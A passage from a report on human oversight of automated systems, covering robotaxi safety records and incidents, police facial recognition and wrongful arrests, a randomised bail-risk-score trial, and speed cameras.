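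### Why supervising a car is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Taking over requires skills that fade when the machine does the work every day, and operators need those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong.

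Better software can therefore make a supervised car more dangerous. Suppose a Level 2 car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learned not to trust it, corrects 99% of them. One mistake goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software until the car makes one only every 1,000 miles. The driver relaxes and corrects 80% of them, so one goes uncorrected every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before. With these invented figures, the improvement reduces uncorrected mistakes only if the driver still corrects more than 90% of them.

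Even a willing driver needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, prompted 26 people in a simulated automated car travelling at 70 miles an hour to take back control when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their responses were slower and more varied when they had been reading. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not understand the traffic, so regaining adequate control takes much longer, as the studies Wagner cites found.

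A Level 3 car must therefore detect early when it cannot handle a situation. The driver of a Level 2 car often gets no prompt and has to notice that the software has missed a lorry parked across the lane.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, warns that supervising partial automation is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In 2024 it rated the safeguards that 14 partially automated (Level 2) systems use to keep drivers attentive, and gave 11 its lowest grade. That year the IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

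These findings offer little evidence of benefit, but they do not show that supervised cars crash more often than ordinary ones. The argument that the middle levels of automation are the most dangerous rests mainly on research into attention and on particular fatal crashes, such as those at Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, when a driver was supposed to be watching. Ranking the levels by crashes per mile would require mileage figures that American companies do not have to publish.

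### Waymo's crash record

Waymo voluntarily reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, its researchers use police records of crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common on busy streets. They also raise their estimate of human injury crashes, because about 32% of these are not reported to the police.

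| Crashes with any injury, over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

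The table includes every crash involving a Waymo, regardless of who was at fault. Rear-end collisions make up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

Waymo had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with the 58 its benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the size of the reduction is uncertain. If such crashes happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right. The count may still rise, because Waymo does not classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.

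Waymo's researchers have published their methods and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. In 2024, after 7.1 million miles, they reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the types of crash that driverless cars have. They have since refined the benchmark and the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, but the injury estimate has barely changed, so the early result was probably not luck.

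### Independent checks

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, is the most thorough outside check. Throughout the study period, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers don't report such contact. The researchers therefore read the operators' descriptions of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

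That left 64 crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Judging whether a crash was reportable from short and partly redacted descriptions is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They found that rear-end collisions persist mainly because other vehicles run into the Waymo, as happened in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle cases.

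The two analyses give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its taxis work, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's injury rate in the city is 90% lower than its own benchmark and 76% lower than the IIHS figure, a large reduction in either case.

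There is much less independent evidence on people outside cars. The IIHS sample contained one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the figure is almost meaningless. The evidence for large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists comes mainly from Waymo's own analysis.

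Insurance claims offer evidence that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower than those for human drivers, and its bodily injury claims 92% lower. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage does not come only from comparing new cars with old ones.

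Injuries fell partly because fewer people were there to be hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty. This is a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or even reverse it.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for asking how a city's streets would change if Waymos replaced ordinary traffic. But a particular passenger might otherwise have taken a bus or ridden with a sober professional driver, and Waymo says that no public data exist for comparing crash rates with those of taxis. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if the technology proves less dangerous, there are many better ways to make roads safer. A good crash record does not answer that objection, which is about where governments should focus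 their effort.

None of these figures can be applied to other companies. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that also ran driverless taxis, had 41 comparable crashes in driverless operation, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Tesla has now launched its Cybercab in Austin, and the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

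These results also do not show that removing the driver made the cars safer. Waymo removed its drivers after years of supervised testing, from cars with expensive sensors, in places it had chosen, so the system was already highly capable when it was given a high degree of autonomy. The most informative comparison would be of the same cars with and without a supervisor. Waymo's cars had another 25 crashes of this severity under supervision, but Teoh and colleagues could not work out whether the supervisors helped, because the company publishes only its driverless mileage.

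### Too few miles to judge deaths

Death is the most serious harm on the road, but it is very rare per mile. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles Waymo covered. Waymo had none, but there is about a one-in-three chance that average drivers would also have had none.

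The fleet has since driven 271 million miles, over which the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo has had about three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, not counting any that still await a police report. If all three were fatal, the lower number could plausibly be due to chance, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. If none were, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Over a much shorter record, no analysis could have distinguished a safer fleet from chance, as CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) pointed out when Waymo had driven 96 million miles.

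A count of fatal crashes also gives little information about who caused them. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes they studied.

### Two failures with no driver aboard

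On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran into her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do in such cases, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably added to her injuries.

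A human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too, but few would then have driven on without finding out where she was. The Cruise car's software treated the collision as over and moved to clear the road, which is normally sensible, but the car dragged her as it went. The manoeuvre took only seconds, and no person approved it. Cruise's first written reports to the NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit later that month, Cruise stopped its driverless operations everywhere, and General Motors gave up the taxi business the following year.

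Contact with a person can help after a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

In Austin the same month, a remote assistant made things worse by giving a driverless car the wrong answer about a school bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both its stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo's software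 sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

The software correctly stopped the car and identified the right question, but the human assistant who reviewed the situation got the answer wrong. The NTSB is still investigating the cause, so it is not yet clear whether the assistant had a poor view, too little time or too little training.

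Asking a person is a safeguard only if the design allows for the person being wrong. Waymo could have made the wrong answer less dangerous by requiring a second assistant to confirm any "No", or by having the car wait until its own cameras showed the bus's arms folding in. Either check would be worth a minute's unnecessary wait, because driving on too early could kill a child.

### What regulators did about repeated faults

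The assistant's mistake explains one incident in a series. By 1 December 2025, Austin's school district had counted 20 times that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools knew of six such incidents. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, but the twentieth citation in Austin came after that date. The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away while pupils were getting on and off buses, and said Waymo refused.

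In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for another software update, which required no trip to a garage. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the school bus violations had happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

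It is unknown whether Waymos pass school buses more often than human drivers do, because there is no human rate per mile to compare with. Five human drivers did so on that January morning, which suggests that the human rate is not low. The comparison matters less under human rights law than it does when assessing crashes, because children crossing in front of a stopped bus are an identifiable group facing a danger that the authorities know about. If a state has reasonable measures available to protect them, it cannot justify leaving them exposed on the grounds that pedestrians in general are safer.

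California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted on similar grounds when it barred Waymo from freeways, where the company had begun to carry passengers in November 2025. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). After the rides resumed, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo, which pointed out that the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, according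 to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

The favourable statistics exclude freeways, so they cannot resolve the regulator's concern. Cars travel faster there, and one that misreads a row of cones may drive into an area where people are working on foot.

Cars that run the same software tend to repeat the same mistake, as the Michigan computer did with its wage-averaging rule. Three such cars entered the same closed zone, and in May Waymo suspended service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its taxis kept driving into flooded streets. One good update corrects the whole fleet at once, but the school bus and freeway cases show that a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a fault.

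### Who bears the remaining risk

Passengers have at least chosen the ride and benefit from it, but they have little control when something goes wrong. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone in May with police in pursuit, told CBS News that he had thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

Pedestrians, cyclists and road workers had no say in whether driverless cars would share their roads. Most of them are probably safer around a Waymo than around an average driver, and the company's figures imply 87 fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian over 271 million miles. But people who were spared an injury do not know it, while construction workers who see a robotaxi coming through the cones know they are in danger. Robotaxis also create dangers of their own. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a cyclist in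 San Francisco sued Waymo after a passenger opened a door into her path. She alleged that the car had stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane.

A larger fleet exposes more people to the risk of a crash. Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times, but crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more of them on the road. As with automated decisions, total harm can rise while each mile becomes safer, unless the extra miles replace ones that people would have driven.

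Driverless cars can endanger people by delaying ambulances, a risk that crash statistics do not record. Shortly after two in the morning on 1 March 2026, a shooting in Austin killed three people and injured fifteen. An empty Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and the crew had to take another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it to a garage. Within twenty minutes, firefighters reported up to five more Waymos obstructing the emergency corridor nearby, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. San Francisco's emergency services had complained of similar obstructions for years. None of these cars hit anyone, so the incidents do not lower Waymo's safety score, and a family that blamed a death on the delay would have to prove that the delay caused it.

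Human drivers also block ambulances, but an officer can wave or shout at them, and they usually move. An empty car needs another way to take instructions from emergency responders. California's new rules for driverless cars, which took effect in July 2026, require a company to answer a call from responders within 30 seconds and, if they close off an area, to get its cars out within two minutes, according to Centrum.cz. The rules also let police report traffic violations to the manufacturer.

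## Policing and bail, where most systems only advise

Unlike a driverless taxi, the software that police and criminal courts use mostly advises. It offers a possible facial match or a risk score, and an officer or a judge decides what to do. Yet a mistake can put an innocent person in jail for months, a more serious harm than most car crashes cause.

### From a photograph to an arrest

Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, they compare an image of an unknown suspect with stored photographs. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find.

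A retrospective facial recognition search starts with an image, often a frame from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those of every photograph in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An officer picks one of them, or none. Investigators may show the chosen photograph to a witness in a line-up and then ask a judge for an arrest warrant.

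Large databases contain many lookalikes. If face recognition software mistakes one person for another only once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would still turn up about ten innocent people. When the culprit's photograph is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. The similarity score measures how alike two images are on a scale that the software's maker chose, so an "85% match" does not mean an 85% chance that the police have the right person.

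Human checks could stop a false match at four points.

| Check | What could reveal the mistake | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reads the candidate list | Differences in age, build or tattoos | Every candidate resembles the suspect, because the software chose them for that |
| An investigator looks for other evidence | Work, bank or travel records that place the person elsewhere | The investigator looks only for evidence that supports the match |
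| A witness views a line-up | The witness picks somebody else, or nobody | The candidate looks more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up |
| A judge considers the warrant | The judge asks what else links the person to the crime | The application does not explain that the match is unconfirmed |

INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* attributes the investigators' failures to automation bias, in which officers try to confirm the face the software presents when they should look for reasons to doubt it.

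A line-up based on a facial recognition search is not independent evidence, because the search has already shaped it. The search picked the candidate because he resembles the real culprit. Officers then assume he is the culprit and choose other photographs that resemble him. A witness who remembers the real culprit well is therefore likely to pick the candidate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made this argument in a lawsuit that Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes.

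Reason also describes a case of this kind from Jacksonville, Florida, where a man bought a car from a stranger in a car park in April 2025 and later learned that it was stolen. Investigators ran footage from the car park through the software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed that he had been at work. The only other investigative step that Reason could identify was a photo line-up shown to the buyer and his brother. Richardson spent 86 days in jail and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

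The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor. A year earlier, the sheriff had said about another case that he would throw out any officer who offered a match alone as grounds for an arrest. A line-up built around the match formally satisfies the sheriff's rule. Detroit accepted a stricter rule in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. That rule bars arrests based on a line-up that follows directly from a face search, unless other evidence links the person to the crime.

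### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. The police had security footage of her, but they searched with the photograph on one of the fake cards. They used Clearview AI, a commercial service that West Fargo's police licensed and Fargo's police often asked to use. It returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother living about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

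Police in Fargo and West Fargo both saw the match. West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, and one of their captains called facial recognition "close to a last-ditch effort", according to the lawsuit described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Fargo police obtained an arrest warrant. The lawsuit alleges that Fargo detective Lucas Heck presented the match as a positive identification and left out that nobody had confirmed it. Heck allegedly did not check Lipps's travel or bank records or show the bank tellers a photo line-up, as 24 Chasa's *Американка прекара 108 дни в затвора заради погрешно лицево разпознаване с AI* reports. The woman in the footage had a different build and lacked the tattoo Lipps has on her neck.

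On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after a neighbour's four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail, and she says nobody interviewed her in that time. North Dakota then had her transferred, charged her with eight felonies and set bail at $100,000. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps alleges in her complaint that the jails denied her medication and dentures, and that she had lost her home, car and belongings by the time she got out.

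Fargo's officials admitted errors at a press conference in March 2026. The police chief at the time said that officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the footage from the banks, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). He added that a person's photograph on a fake card does not prove that the person used it. His remark raises the possibility that the software correctly matched a real picture of Lipps that the thief had put on the card. If so, a more accurate program would have led to the same arrest, because officers treated a match to the photograph as evidence that she had committed the crime.

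Lipps sued for $10 million in September 2026. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), and her allegations about the detective remain unproven. The case still allows a rare comparison, because two police forces received the same match from the same advisory system. West Fargo stopped there, while Fargo had Lipps jailed. West Fargo's policy and the state's both forbid officers to rely on a match alone. Fargo has since banned this use of the software.

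### Sixteen known cases

By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the count at 15 by June 2026. Most recently, in September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put it at 16 or more. The lists differ, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted only nine documented cases in March 2026.

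The true number of cases is probably higher than sixteen. Few rules require police to disclose a search, and Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says that some officers deliberately leave it out of their notes. The cases show that human review can fail badly here, but they do not yield an error rate, because nobody publishes the number of searches and the count leaves out false matches that officers rightly discarded, as West Fargo's police did.

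Most of the people wrongly arrested after false facial recognition matches were Black. When seven cases were known, Wessler wrote that nearly all of them involved Black people. Tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, but the best algorithms now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Robert Dillon, the man in that lawsuit, is white. Police forces that keep old software don't benefit from these improvements, and better software doesn't stop an officer from ignoring an alibi.

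### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police mostly use live facial recognition from vans. Cameras capture the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist the force compiled for that day. When it finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. The system deletes the biometric data of everyone else.

Facial recognition led to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Such totals may include arrests that the software did not prompt. Suffolk's police reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, but two of them came during an operation in which the software had raised no alert. Police also scan many people for each arrest. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001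 faces in a year and made 26 arrests, or about one for every 15,600 faces.

Live facial recognition produces few false alerts per face scanned. Government guidance for immigration officers says that false alerts should generally stay at or below 0.1%, according to Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*. If that means one per 1,000 faces, the limit is loose. Four operations in Southampton scanned 61,394 people and produced 20 confirmed alerts, so the guidance would have allowed about 61 false ones, three times as many. The Met's rate is far lower, with ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, according to its annual report. Eight of the ten people were Black, but determining whether this was bias would require knowing who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlists.

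#### What the officer's decision adds

An officer on the street can correct a false alert within minutes by looking at the person and asking a few questions. The typical harm is therefore much smaller than in a retrospective search, where the suspect may be in another state and not learn of the match until marshals arrive.

But an officer can also turn a brief mistake into a worse one. In February 2024, the Met's software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Brothers can look alike to people as well as to software, so an officer who compares the two faces is only repeating the software's test. Asking the man's name would be a better check.

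The same weakness appeared in a retrospective search. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. The force also admitted in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. A human check adds little if it uses the same evidence as the machine. In the experiments by Berger and colleagues, too, a second person often repeated the AI's error.

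#### The Bridges ruling and the law since

In the leading British case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges sued over two occasions in Cardiff when the force's facial recognition cameras had probably scanned him, once in a shopping street and once at a protest. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. The interference with private life lacked a proper basis in law because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was therefore also deficient. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

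The force argued that human review protected against bias, because nobody would be stopped unless two people, at least one of them a police officer, agreed with the alert. The judges did not accept this argument, noting that people also make mistakes, particularly when they try to identify a stranger.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and held that the cameras' scanning of many other people did not give it more weight. This is hard to reconcile with the UN Guiding Principles, which count the number of people affected as part of a harm's severity. A court deciding one man's complaint may reasonably judge the same cameras differently from an official assessing the whole programme.

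The Met wrote a new policy in September 2024, and Thompson challenged it together with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Local Government Lawyer reports that they found the policy complied with the rights to private life, expression and assembly, and rejected the argument that it left officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the claimants' narrow focus on the policy's clarity left significant questions unanswered. A clear policy can still permit a disproportionate operation, and an officer can follow it and still treat someone badly.

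Britain has no statute written specifically for police facial recognition. The government promised one on 4 November in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), along with independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomed the plan and cited "a real police officer making the final decision" as one of the safeguards. The bill has not yet reached Parliament. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner notes in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that practice differs between forces and that the plan does not yet explain how to measure necessity and proportionality.

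Retrospective searches need the new rules at least as much as the vans do. In August 2026, the UK's data protection regulator published audits of five police forces and found better compliance for live recognition than for retrospective searches. It also raised concerns about demographic differences in the algorithm used for retrospective searches. The government says it has independently tested a more accurate replacement, which forces can adopt from 2027.

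### The bail trial in Dane County

Police who act on a face match often have little other information, whereas a judge at a bail hearing usually has a good deal. The best experiment on advisory systems in criminal justice tested what a risk score adds to the information a judge already has.

The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases people on a promise to return, and cash bail, which they must pay to be released. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), meant to help with this choice, uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns these scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

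*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The clerks assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

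Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the score's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Set cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Chose a signature bond when the score recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
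| Set cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. To match the score, the judge switched to cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, so its overall use barely changed.

#### How the researchers compared errors

It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better, because nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose 30 of every 100 arrestees would miss court if released on a signature bond. Because the groups were assigned at random, that number should be about the same in both. If 20 of every 100 people in the group without scores get a signature bond and miss court, and only 18 of every 100 do in the group with scores, the judge with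 the scores must have set cash bail for about two more of the people who would have missed court. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total of 30. The same reasoning gives the difference in how often the judge set cash bail for people who would have come to court without it.

The judge followed the advice slightly more often, but the score made no significant difference to either kind of error, whether arrestees were men or women, white or non-white.

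Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for how the score would perform alone, since no arrestee's bail was decided that way. The score would have required cash bail needlessly from more people than the judge did, especially among non-white arrestees, and it did not clearly miss fewer of those who went on to commit crimes or skip court. Which did better depends on how much weight each error gets. For violent crime, the judge did better if one needless demand for cash counted at least 0.35 times as much as one missed offender. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below those values the result was unclear, and the score did not do better at any value the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open language model they asked to decide from the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

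In this court, having a judge make the decision lowered the risk compared with using the score alone, which supports keeping the judge. But the score did not measurably help the judge, so a county has little reason to buy it.

The trial covers only one county, and the analysis uses interim data on about 40% of the enrolled cases. The same court handled cases with and without the score, so judges may have carried habits learned from the score into the other cases, which would hide part of its effect. Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of lost liberty, because some people pay and go home. The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues found suggestive signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, so a larger sample might show effects on particular groups that the average conceals.

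#### What other studies of judges found

The Dane County result is consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review, in *Man and Machine*, of research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. The review concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrule them. The review found no sign of over-reliance, and in one Virginia study the advice's influence faded over time.

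Overrides did not always improve decisions. In Virginia, judges who departed from the advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. A study of 62 judges elsewhere found that a minority outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of details such as aggravating circumstances. The less accurate judges were too ready to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct.

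Better software might also produce different results. Pretrial scores such as the PSA have an "area under the curve" of 0.64 to 0.73. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or miss court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a more complex model in 2018 and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with judges' decisions. They also found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. But the simulation relied on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and the only field trial so far, in Dane County, tested a simpler score.

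Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose their studies through targeted searches, so they may have missed some. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with the wrongful arrests is that a bail judge has information the score lacks, and a defence lawyer may be in the room to contest the score. Fargo's detective had a match and, according to the lawsuit, did not look for anything else. But the two sets of evidence differ in kind, because the trial includes every eligible case, while the list of wrongful arrests contains only failures.

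### The speed camera

A speed camera involves far less human judgment than any of these systems. It measures a car's speed, photographs the number plate and sends the record to an office that finds the registered keeper and posts a notice. In some countries an employee glances at the photograph first. Like Michigan's MiDAS system, older cameras are probably not AI under the Council of Europe's definition, but both come close to deciding cases without a person.

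Few people regard speed cameras as a serious threat to human rights, with good reason. The rule is simple, and the camera measures exactly what the law forbids. The offence usually does not depend on the driver's intent. The usual penalty in England is £100 and three points on the driving licence, and a driver can go to court instead of paying. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights even accepted a British law that makes a car's keeper say who was driving, partly because the keeper has to give so little information.

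Speed cameras can still harm many people. If a technician enters a limit of 30 miles an hour for a 40 mph road, a camera might fine 5,000 innocent drivers before anyone notices. Some would lose their licences, since 12 penalty points in three years normally mean a ban, and some of those could lose their jobs. But the office has a record of every fine, and can return the money and remove the points.

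| System | Who decides | Usual cost of a mistake | When the person can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective face search | An officer, and often a judge | Hours to months in custody | After the arrest |
| Live facial recognition | An officer | A stop in the street | Within minutes |
| MiDAS | Mostly the computer | Repaying benefits plus a penalty of up to four times as much | Before paying, if the notice arrived |
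| Speed camera | The machine, or nearly so | A fine and licence points | Before paying |

In this table, more autonomy does not always mean more severe harm. MiDAS and the speed camera had similar autonomy and both came with a right of appeal, but MiDAS did far more harm because its penalties could ruin people and many of the accused never saw its notices, so they could not appeal before the harm was done.

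Autonomy still matters. Suppose human review would remove ten mistakes from every 1,000 decisions. With a speed camera, it would spare ten drivers a fine that could have been refunded. With a face search that led automatically to an arrest, it would spare ten people time in a cell, which nobody could give back. Review of the kind West Fargo's police carried out is therefore well worth the effort for face searches and nearly optional for speeding fines.

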